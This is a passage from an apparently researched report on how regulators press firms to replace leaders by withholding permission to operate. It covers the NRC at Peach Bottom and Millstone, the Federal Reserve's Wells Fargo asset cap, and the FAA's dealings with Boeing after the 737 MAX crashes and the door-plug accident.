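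In 2007, a jury convicted David Geisen, the manager of design engineering, of making false statements to the NRC, after the judge told jurors that deliberate ignorance could count as knowledge. In the NRC's own proceedings, Geisen argued that the agency had to prove he actually knew the statements were false. According to the NRC, a licensing board, which hears disputes within the agency, set aside the order banning him in a decision issued in August 2009. The commissioners upheld that decision a year later. The order had taken effect immediately, so by then he had served more than three and a half years of a five-year ban.

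### Criminal liability without knowledge

American courts can sometimes convict executives of violations they did not know about. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse where the company stored food. Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted.

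Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors had to prove only that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he intended it or took part in it. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

Park was fined $250, and his conviction did not bar him from running the company. But a conviction of this kind can lead to a ban under a separate law. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers. The US health department excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had the power to exclude them but had not justified the length of the exclusion.

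A similar offence for reactors would let prosecutors charge Eastmere's chief executive even if she had never asked what the licence required. But the doctrine mostly concerns food, drugs and comparable threats to public welfare, and the main criminal provision of American nuclear law covers only wilful violations. The state can convict a food executive without proving knowledge, but must prove it to bar a nuclear executive under the deliberate misconduct rule. This is odd, because a ban does not have to imply that the executive deserves punishment, and so should arguably require less proof of blame than a conviction.

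### Agencies as judges in their own cases

When the OCC or the NRC seeks to ban someone, the same agency brings the charge and makes the final decision, subject to review in court. The Supreme Court limited this arrangement in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined a fund manager for fraud through in-house proceedings, and the Court held that he was entitled to a jury. It reasoned that the Seventh Amendment protects the right to a jury trial in cases that resemble traditional lawsuits for damages, and that a case seeking a fine meant to punish or deter does so.

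On 4 June 2026 the court reached a different result in *FCC v. AT&T*, which the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes as a significant sequel. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon over their handling of customers' location data, and the court upheld the FCC's process by eight votes to one. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026) explains that a company can refuse to pay such a penalty. The government must then sue to collect it, and the company can have a jury decide the whole case from scratch.

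The penalties in banking law look more like the SEC's. If a banker does not pay, the regulator can sue, but section 1818 does not let the court reconsider whether the penalty was valid. An executive facing a penalty like Stumpf's would therefore have a serious argument that he is entitled to a jury trial. Government lawyers could reply that bank supervision falls under an exception for "public rights", a category of disputes that Congress may assign to agencies.

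Both rulings concern money, whereas an order to leave a post is closer to an injunction, which judges have traditionally granted without a jury. Agencies can therefore probably keep deciding removals and bans themselves. Their position is strongest when the ban plainly protects the public, and weaker in a case like Stumpf's, where a court might suspect that the purpose was to punish him because he had left his bank more than three years earlier.

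The telephone companies also complained that the FCC's assessments damage their reputations before any court hears the case, as CNA's *US Supreme Court backs FCC in clash with wireless carriers over fines* reports. An individual has more to lose from an early decision, because a suspended executive is out of work while she waits for a hearing. If courts extend *Jarkesy* to bank penalties, a regulator that wants both a ban and a fine may have to prove the same facts twice, once at its own hearing and once to a jury.

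## Making permission to operate depend on new leadership

A regulator has to prove a case against an executive to ban her. It can avoid that burden by withholding something the firm needs, such as permission to run a reactor, until the firm has leaders the regulator trusts. The directors then decide whom to remove, without a hearing on the chief executive's conduct.

The NRC relies on this approach partly by choice. *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended that the NRC require its inspections to assess managers' competence. The NRC agreed that competence was "instrumental" to safety but refused, saying the results would be neither comprehensive nor direct. It judges the plant instead, and a company with a closed plant has to work out for itself whether its managers are the problem.

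The pressure to change leaders comes from the cost of staying closed. GAO reported an NRC estimate that a shutdown cost a company between $249,000 and $310,000 a day. Suppose Eastmere's reactor is closed, and its directors believe the regulator would let it reopen six months sooner under a new chief executive. At $280,000 a day, keeping the current one costs about $50 million, and few executives are worth that to their shareholders. But the directors will keep her if they expect the regulator to give way when electricity runs short in the winter, or to be satisfied with a new organisation chart.

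### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator there who appeared to be asleep on duty, and the agency called the company in to discuss it. In a performance review a year later, the NRC criticised staff for complacency in following procedures and managers for concentrating on compliance instead of finding out why problems kept happening. The agency proposed a fine for operators' errors, having already imposed three for similar violations.

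In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric, which had designed the reactors, and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers tried without success to tell the company's managers what was going on, then went to the NRC.

The tip reached the agency's regional office on 24 March 1987. One week later the NRC ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours; Unit 2 was already out of service for refuelling. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly on the shift that started at 11 p.m., and their supervisors and the plant's managers either knew or should have known. At least once, most of the operators on a shift and their superintendent were asleep at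 the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. In company interviews, staff also described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room.

The NRC issued the order because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. There had been no accident, and the agency did not have to show that one was likely. The company had to submit a detailed plan for safe operation and get it approved before either reactor could restart. The NRC's summaries of the order mention no demand for dismissals. As of 1997, this was the only time the NRC had ordered a company to shut down an operating plant.

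### The plan that blamed the plant

Philadelphia Electric submitted its plan in August 1987. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists the four root causes given in the plan. Three concerned the plant: poor leadership by its managers, a failure to train enough replacement operators in time, and a culture that had not adapted to nuclear requirements. The fourth was that corporate management had been slow to see how serious the problems were becoming.

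The executives defended the plan before the NRC's commissioners in September. The chairman, Lando Zech, blamed sloppy management and told the executives the plant would not reopen soon. A spokesman called his remarks the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). On 8 October the NRC's staff put the plan aside, objecting that it neither dealt with the company's inability to find its own problems nor connected the causes with the proposed remedies.

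The next day the company announced a reorganisation. In November, still run by the same people, it sent the NRC the first half of a new plan. The company had reworded the fourth cause to admit that corporate management had failed to recognise the problems and so had not done enough about them.

### The letter to the directors

The most direct criticism of Philadelphia Electric's head office came from the nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. On 11 January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chair of a special committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he placed overall responsibility on the company's corporate nuclear organisation. The company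 had removed the plant manager, the shift superintendents and others, yet apparently nobody at head office had faced any consequences. Pate warned that operators there and at other plants would conclude that the company had made scapegoats of the plant's staff.

He also dismissed the reorganisation. In his experience, the same managers in a different arrangement usually could not, or would not, raise standards. He did not think hiring one outsider as the senior nuclear officer would be enough either.

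Philadelphia Electric had a serious reply to the charge that head office was at fault for the problems at Peach Bottom. It also ran a newer plant, Limerick, which had good ratings, and a bad corporate organisation should have harmed both plants. Pate answered that new plants at companies with older ones had done well without exception, because the companies sent them their best people. If he was right, Limerick's ratings were weak evidence that head office was sound. The company's chief operating officer had also told Pate that outside consultants had traced the problems to Peach Bottom alone. A day later the president of the consulting firm told Pate the opposite, and said he had made this clear to the company weeks before.

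On 29 January John Austin, the company's president and chief operating officer, forwarded the letter to the NRC. He said it raised no new substantive issues. He also wrote that he, the chief executive and the senior nuclear managers accepted full responsibility, and that the company was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear work. In March Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, retired. The senior vice president for nuclear power moved to a construction project at Limerick. Joseph Paquette became chairman, president and chief executive, and Corbin McNeill became head of the nuclear business.

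Nobody outside the boardroom can say exactly what moved the directors, but plausibly the closure made them willing to act and Pate told them what to do. The reactors had been idle for almost a year by then, and the company estimated that the shutdown cost $58 million in 1987 alone. But the directors had lived with that cost for months without replacing anyone at the top. In his letter, Pate gave them a diagnosis that the NRC had declined to spell out, and he asked the company to pass copies to every director, the plant's co-owners, its insurer and the NRC. The departures followed within about two months.

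### Getting the reactors back

The new leaders submitted a revised plan in April 1988 that reflected the change in leadership and some of INPO's recommendations. In August the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, then a record. It also fined 33 current and former operators $500 to $1,000 each, the first penalties it had imposed on individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The agency decided against revoking the operators' licences, partly because corporate, plant and shift managers bore much of the responsibility for the climate in which operators slept on the job.

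The NRC accepted the plan in October and sent a team to check the company's progress in February 1989. On 17 April the commissioners voted 3–0 to permit a restart, with conditions that Chilk (1989), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded. The staff were to monitor closely whether the company kept its commitments, and to continue talks with Pennsylvania and Maryland about their outstanding concerns. (A fourth commissioner stood aside because he had once served on Philadelphia Electric's board.)

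The NRC gave permission to operate in stages. Its *Modification of Requirements of Order* (26 April 1989) let the company run Unit 2 at up to 35% of full power. To get a final release from the order, the company first had to show that its changes worked in a running plant. The NRC did not inspect Unit 3's readiness until that November.

After a change of leadership, granting permission to operate in stages works better than granting it in a single decision. Managers of an idle reactor rarely have to choose between safety and output, so good behaviour during a shutdown is weak evidence of how they will run the plant. At 35% power they have to make such choices while the regulator can still stop them with little disruption.

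### How INPO puts pressure on executives

INPO cannot close a plant or dismiss anyone. It sends a team, including staff from other nuclear companies, to watch how people at a plant work. The team then reviews its findings with the chief executive in person at an exit meeting. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating, and in the Peach Bottom case the lowest category was 5. It evaluates weak plants again sooner than usual and visits them in between to check progress.

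The chief executive therefore hears the criticism from people in his own industry and cannot easily say that they don't understand the business. His insurer sees it too. Since 1984 Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited had insured Philadelphia Electric only on the condition that INPO send it a copy of each evaluation.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives the standard account of how this system developed. Rees drew on well over one hundred interviews and found that self-regulation had been surprisingly successful in raising safety standards after Three Mile Island. The title refers to the risk the companies share. A bad accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each has a reason to care how the others are run.

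The Peach Bottom case supports only part of this account. INPO found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the two top executives. After its next evaluation, a year later, it gave the plant the lowest rating, 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, found him and his colleagues defensive, and wrote again. In April 1986 he flew to Philadelphia to meet them privately. The rating improved to 4 that autumn but fell back to 5 in September 1987. INPO had correctly identified a leadership problem more than two years before the NRC's order, but the leaders stayed. Pate's chronology also mentions no action by the insurer.

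Even after the shutdown, the company at first refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation. Pate had to insist that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. When INPO's reviewer finally saw the file, it contained about seven inches of interview material, and nobody had written an analysis of it.

This is good evidence for the main objection to secret peer review, that it needs a credible public regulator behind it. A chief executive can ignore a private rating if doing so has no consequences. Secrecy makes this easier, because people living near the plant can't object to a rating they never hear about. Staff may speak more frankly to inspectors who won't publish what they say, but this does little good if executives don't act on what the inspectors learn.

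The public regulator, the NRC, had also been patient. By mid-1986 it had reached much the same view of Peach Bottom's management as INPO, and that November its chairman met the chief executive privately to express concern. But it let the plant run until the engineers came forward. At Davis-Besse in 2001, senior NRC officials again delayed a shutdown that their staff wanted. An industry body that relies on a regulator's threats has less influence over companies that know the regulator rarely carries them out.

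INPO and Philadelphia Electric also disagreed about what the NRC wanted to see. The company's new plan added a lot of oversight, including quality inspectors on every shift, a special management assistance staff and outside experts to advise the board. Pate thought some of this was necessary but the total was excessive. It signaled to line managers that their superiors did not trust them, and he suspected the company of using the NRC's perceived wishes as a crutch. He pointed out that the General Electric engineers had also been an outside layer of oversight. His complaint applies to conditional permission generally, because a company that wants to restart its plant will offer whatever a regulator can easily count, and that favors new committees over good managers.

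### Millstone and the treatment of staff concerns

Northeast Utilities, which owned the three-reactor Millstone station in Connecticut, took Unit 2 out of service in February 1996 and Unit 3 in March because of faults in safety equipment. The NRC also discovered that the company had been operating the station outside its approved design for years. In June, according to NRC (1998), the NRC placed all three units in a category of plants that could not restart without the commissioners' authorisation. The company had already stopped the reactors itself, so the NRC could control when they restarted without first ordering a shutdown.

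The agency then attached two conditions. In August it ordered the company to hire outsiders to verify that it was correcting its design problems. In October it issued a second order, on how managers treated employees who raised safety concerns, which required the company to produce a plan for handling these concerns and pay for an independent team to oversee it. A review team had concluded that the work environment and management failures were primary reasons for the continuing trouble (NRC 1996).

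The NRC had to approve the team's qualifications, and nobody who had worked directly on Millstone could join. The team would audit the company's investigations, survey the employees, and report to the NRC and the company at the same time. This arrangement was to last until the company's performance showed that it had corrected the conditions that led to the order. The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, which held about a dozen public meetings with the NRC and the company near the site, starting in May 1997.

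By then Northeast Utilities had already recruited a new chief, Bruce Kenyon, the president of a South Carolina utility, in 1996, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC addressed its October order to him, so it used its leverage more to find out whether he had changed anything than to get a new chief.

Surveying employees is a sensible way to do that. The head of maintenance at Eastmere objected in writing, and the outcome depended on what happened to his objection. An inspector who asks maintenance staff whether they still bother to object might learn that another postponement is coming, while one who looks only at pipes would find out after the fact. But employees who want their plant to reopen have a reason to give positive answers.

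In 1998 the commissioners accepted that the company had improved enough on this point for Unit 3 to restart, on condition that Little Harbor stayed. NEAC, a state advisory council on nuclear energy, recorded that Unit 2 restarted in May 1999. The commissioners had lifted the October order by then. One of them, in a vote published by NRC (1999), cited seven months of sustained good performance with little help from the consultants. He still supported keeping them for a time, and mentioned a recent report by the agency's inspector general and another new management structure at the site.

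### The cap on Wells Fargo's growth

A supervisor can't sensibly close a large, solvent bank for two years while its board considers new management, because the closure would immediately hurt depositors and borrowers and might start a panic. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve instead let Wells Fargo keep serving its customers but barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, when it held $1.95 trillion of assets, according to American Banker's *Fed drops hammer on Wells Fargo as four board members ousted*. The American cap on Boeing's production in 2024 rested on a similar idea.

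The order followed the scandal over unauthorised accounts, for which the OCC later banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive. It gave the bank 60 days to submit plans to improve board oversight and the control of compliance and operational risk. Outsiders would review the work. Wells Fargo (2018) explained that the cap would stay until the Federal Reserve had approved the plans and the bank had carried them out.

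The Federal Reserve's press release about the order, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), also announced that the bank would replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. The order itself did not require this, as the law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out in *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*. The Los Angeles Times wrote in *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018) that the bank was "apparently" responding to the regulator. On the day of the press release, the Federal Reserve also published three letters, two reprimanding Stumpf and a former lead independent director and one criticising the current board.

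This is close to informal pressure, because the order had a legal basis and written conditions but the four departures had neither. To remove those directors formally, the Federal Reserve would have had to establish misconduct, effect and culpability for each of them, and they could have appealed. Instead they lost their seats without any published finding against them individually. They may have deserved it, and the process was quicker, but an innocent director would have had no better chance of keeping the seat than a negligent one.

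In 2018 Wells Fargo said it was confident of meeting the conditions, but the Federal Reserve (2025) did not announce that it had met them all until 3 June 2025. By then Charlie Scharf had replaced Tim Sloan as chief executive. The conditions included a third-party review of the bank's improvements. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision until February 2025, credited "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision" and said all three would have to continue (Reg Report, *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025).

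### Speed, cost and results

| | What the regulator withheld | New leaders | First release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | Permission to run two reactors | New chief executive after about 12 months | After about 25 months, at limited power |
| Millstone | Permission to restart reactors the company had shut | New nuclear chief within the first year | After more than 2 years, for Unit 3 |
| Wells Fargo | Growth above $1.95 trillion in assets | Four directors replaced in the first year, on the announced timetable | After 7 years and 4 months |

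Wells Fargo's restriction lasted longest, probably because the bank could still make money under it. A closed reactor earns nothing, while a bank with capped assets can remain very profitable and look for ways to earn more from the assets it has. The cap was mild enough for regulators to use against a bank of that size, but its mildness also allowed the bank to operate under it for so long.

Peach Bottom's closure cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and its share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) reported that the plant had paid $485,000 in penalties between 1970 and 1987. The shutdown therefore cost around 500 times as much as all those penalties, which helps explain why it got the directors' attention when the fines had not. Wells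 Fargo lost the growth that its cap prevented, and any figure for that loss is a guess. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, it would have been about $470 billion larger by the time the cap was lifted.

This approach also takes up regulators' staff time. In 1989 an NRC regional official told the agency's advisers that the special panels overseeing restarts at Peach Bottom and Pilgrim, another troubled plant, were effective but needed a lot of staff. New inspectors took about 18 months to qualify fully, so a regulator could run only a few such cases at once.

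The best evidence on whether new leadership caused the improvement comes from Peach Bottom's control room, where 24 of the 39 operators at the time of the restart vote had been at the plant when it shut down. If largely the same people worked properly under different managers, the managers probably mattered a great deal. But the company had also retrained all the operators, hired new staff, repaired equipment and replaced the comfortable chairs, with the NRC watching throughout. At Millstone and Wells Fargo, too, new leaders arrived along with new procedures and outside reviewers. The effect of the new leaders cannot be separated from that of the other changes in any of these cases. The distinction may not matter to a regulator that wants a safe plant, but it does to an executive who has lost her job and to anyone deciding whether the next case calls for new leaders or just better procedures.

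The results are encouraging, though the regulators that imposed the restrictions also judged when to end them. When Peach Bottom restarted, the NRC had no set criteria for what it or a company should do after a shutdown, but GAO thought the NRC's actions were reasonable, and an independent review agreed that the plant could reopen. Two decades later the plant, by then under a different owner, Exelon, was in trouble again because security guards had been sleeping. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* criticises the NRC for neither closing the plant nor fining anyone. It also distinguishes this episode from the one in 1987, when operators routinely slept and their managers tolerated it.

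Wells Fargo's record is more disputed. In a letter after the cap was lifted, House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed later penalties against the bank, including a $35 million SEC fine for failing to act in the best interest of its investment clients. Regulators often impose such penalties years after the conduct, so they are a poor guide to how well the bank was run in 2025. But they show that a bank can satisfy a governance order while other regulators still find fault with how it treats customers.

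Success is even harder to judge at a reactor, because a badly run plant can go years without an accident. The NRC had to rely on more immediate signs, such as whether operators followed procedures and whether employees felt able to complain. These signs are useful, but managers know the regulator is checking them and have a strong incentive to make them look good until it lets the plant operate again.

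## How aviation regulators dealt with Boeing's leadership

The FAA can stop Boeing from delivering aircraft, but it cannot dismiss the company's chief executive or choose its accountable executive for safety. Between 2018 and 2026, the agency grounded Boeing's best-selling jet, took back work it had delegated to the company and limited how many aircraft Boeing could build. Boeing changed its chief executive twice in those years.

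### What a manufacturer needs from the FAA

A type certificate approves an aircraft's design. A manufacturer that changes an existing design can apply for an amended certificate, and the FAA granted one for the 737 MAX in March 2017. The MAX was derived from an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

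A production certificate lets the company build aircraft to the approved design. According to a staff memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), the FAA checks compliance mainly through audits, which can catch problems ranging from debris on the factory floor to poor training. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can put it into service.

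The FAA delegates much of the checking to Boeing. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a separate unit of Boeing employees certifies work with the FAA's authority, as AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* describes. These employees know the aircraft well, and without them the agency would need far more engineers of its own. But an employee who finds a fault may delay a delivery that Boeing badly wants to make.

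The FAA can withhold any of these approvals from Boeing or take back the work it has delegated to the company. The resulting loss of sales puts pressure on Boeing's directors, as it does on a nuclear operator's directors when a reactor is closed.

### Two crashes and a grounding

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing another 157.

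Both aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to respond to such a failure and let the aircraft keep flying. Its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The House committee disclosed this estimate at a hearing in December 2019. China was the first to ground the MAX, after the second crash. The FAA followed on 13 March 2019, after most other large regulators had acted.

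The MAX grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The FAA also took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and said its inspectors would review each aircraft in person.

### The rebuke and Muilenburg's dismissal

During 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, repeatedly predicted that the MAX would soon return to service. On 12 December the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, summoned him to a meeting. The agency told Congress that Boeing's schedule was unrealistic, and that some of its public statements gave the impression that the company was trying to hurry the regulator.

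Four days later Boeing announced that it would suspend production of the MAX. On 23 December the directors pushed Muilenburg out, although officially he resigned. Boeing said it needed new leadership to restore confidence and repair its relationships with regulators and customers. The FAA had not publicly asked for his dismissal, but it had legal power over the aircraft and had put informal pressure on Muilenburg. The directors could see the combined harm to Boeing.

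Boeing's directors replaced the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, with David Calhoun, who had sat on the board since 2009. That choice looks worse in light of a later shareholder lawsuit, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), in which Judge Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the claims against the directors proceed. Fortune (2021) reported that she dismissed the claims against individual executives because she attributed to the board the failure to set up a system for monitoring safety.

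Zurn had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true. They alleged that the board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety and no channel for employees' safety complaints to reach directors. Safety had no regular place on the board's agenda until after the second crash. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case, according to Exame's *O caso Boeing 737 MAX levou conselheiros aos tribunais* (2026). If the allegations were accurate, the board dismissed the chief executive for a failure that was partly its own and replaced him with one of its directors.

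### What investigators blamed on leaders

The House report traced the crashes to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It said that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the main factors. Rick Larsen, who led the aviation subcommittee, blamed the priorities of senior managers, who had installed countdown clocks in conference rooms to keep the programme on schedule (WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*).

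Democratic staff wrote the report, so it isn't bipartisan, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. According to the report, both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The committee took this as proof that the rules were inadequate. The same claim would have been a good defence for Muilenburg if the FAA had been able to remove executives as bank regulators can, because that power normally requires misconduct.

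Evidence about Muilenburg personally emerged slowly. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that he had misled investors, without admitting or denying them. In March 2026, seven years after the second crash, a federal judge ruling only on investors' allegations found that they supported a strong inference that, after the first crash, Boeing and its chief executive had knowingly or recklessly told crews to follow procedures that did not adequately address the fault (Mondaq's *Northern District Of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action* (2026)). Prosecutors criminally charged only one person, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

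### New rules and four missing bolts

Congress responded by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to document their safety assessments more fully and to evaluate how pilots will respond to failures, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). It also forbids company supervisors to interfere with employees who do work delegated by the FAA. It does not give the FAA power to vet or remove a chief executive.

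The act did change the design of aircraft. Before certifying the smallest version of the MAX in August 2026, the FAA (2026) required new flight-control software, clearer warnings for pilots and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the largest version, which the agency approved that October, was the first airliner to meet the act in full.

As part of the settlement with shareholders, Boeing also created an Aerospace Safety Committee on its board, separated the jobs of chair and chief executive, and promised to have at least three directors with relevant technical or safety expertise. According to Zurn (2026) in a second Boeing case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the directors then discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

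On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Boeing's main supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets, and workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed the bolts to reach them. They replaced the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. Nobody working on it that day had experience with door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the result. Boeing has since acknowledged that the aircraft "was not reasonably safe in construction" (Adlin, 2026, *Boeing Admits Liability, Seeks Appeal In 737 Door Plug Suit*).

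Managers had told the board about several of the underlying weaknesses: Spirit's defects, the loss of experienced workers since the pandemic, and poor record-keeping. They had also described their efforts to fix each one. Zurn dismissed the shareholders' new claims because Delaware law holds directors liable only if they acted in bad faith, and these directors had tried. A board can follow sensible safety procedures and still oversee a factory that loses track of four bolts. The pension funds that sued have appealed (Corso (2026), in *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court*).

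In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had required in the 2020 act offered a partial explanation. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. For example, the board might receive reports about a new scheme for raising concerns while mechanics doubted that it was safe to use.

### The production cap and Calhoun's departure

Within hours of the accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft. On 24 January it barred Boeing from expanding MAX production, which in effect capped output at 38 aircraft a month. A special audit, finished by 4 March, identified 97 alleged breaches of FAA rules. The agency gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for correcting them and said it would keep the cap until it was satisfied.

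Three weeks later Calhoun announced that he would leave by the end of the year. The chair of the board decided not to stand for re-election, and the head of the commercial aircraft division left immediately. The FAA had not publicly demanded any of these changes. Boeing was also under pressure from airline executives, who were waiting for late aircraft and had asked to meet its directors without Calhoun. Kelly Ortberg, an engineer who had run the aerospace supplier Rockwell Collins, replaced Calhoun in August 2024.

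The FAA then had to judge whether production had improved, and there was reason to doubt its ability to do so. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024) found these processes ineffective. The agency did not use data to decide what to audit, and it did not require its inspectors to review the checks that manufacturers make on the first example of a new part (AIN's *DOT IG* (2024)). The inspector general is now reviewing the FAA's oversight again, this time including other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

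The agency raised the cap to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025 and, after another review, supported a rise to 47 in May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. In late October 2026 Ortberg said Boeing was taking longer than expected to stabilize production at 47, and he now plans to reach 52 in the second half of 2027 (CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026)). Raising output further depends partly on a new assembly line in Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported on 23 November that the FAA still had to audit the line before Boeing could deliver aircraft from it.

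The FAA ran an unusually good test before returning delegated work to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing's own unit issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX aircraft and some 787s. The 787 is a larger model, and the agency had taken over its certificates in 2022 because of production faults. Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. After the two had made similar findings for eight months, the FAA (2026) returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026.

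Both groups of inspectors saw aircraft from the same factories, so a large gap between their findings would have suggested that Boeing's inspectors were too lenient. There was no such gap. However, the comparison could not reveal faults that both groups missed, and Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing the two groups.

### The monitor that Boeing never got

A monitor is an outsider paid by a company to check whether it is keeping its promises to the government. Monitors in criminal cases are usually lawyers with a team of specialists. They read internal records, interview employees, recommend changes and report to both prosecutors and the company. They cannot run the firm or dismiss anyone. A company takes their recommendations seriously because prosecutors can respond to a bad report by extending its obligations or reviving the charge. The consultants at the Millstone reactors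 did similar work for a safety regulator.

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to drop the case after three years if the company met their terms. Boeing paid a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation, and promised to improve its controls against fraud, including those on manufacturing records. Prosecutors did not require a monitor. One reason they gave was that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct, which they attributed to two technical pilots. The House committee had described a much wider problem four months earlier.

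The door plug blew off two days before the three-year agreement ended, as the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, points out in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement. In July the company agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor for three years.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024. He objected that it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor and required the government to consider diversity in its choice. He also said that the government had already watched Boeing for three years and that it was unclear what the company had done to break the first agreement. His ruling could have led to a stronger monitor, but in May 2025 prosecutors, under a new administration, returned with a two-year agreement that required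 no guilty plea and replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant.

The new deal cost Boeing another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for its compliance, safety and quality programmes, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Prosecutors defended the deal by saying a jury might acquit Boeing at trial. Boeing's lawyers said more than 60 families supported it (WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026)).

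O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed the law gave him no choice, but he wrote that the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability". He noted that prosecutors had once wanted an independent monitor and were now relying on a consultant chosen by Boeing. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case, according to Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

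A monitor appointed in 2021 might have helped, though a fraud lawyer could not have done an aircraft inspector's job. Workers at Renton left no record when they removed the bolts. If they often left work unrecorded, an outsider could have noticed by comparing a sample of repairs with the paperwork. A consultant chosen by the company can make the same comparison, but has more to lose by reporting the results to prosecutors.

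### Did the FAA need a power to dismiss?

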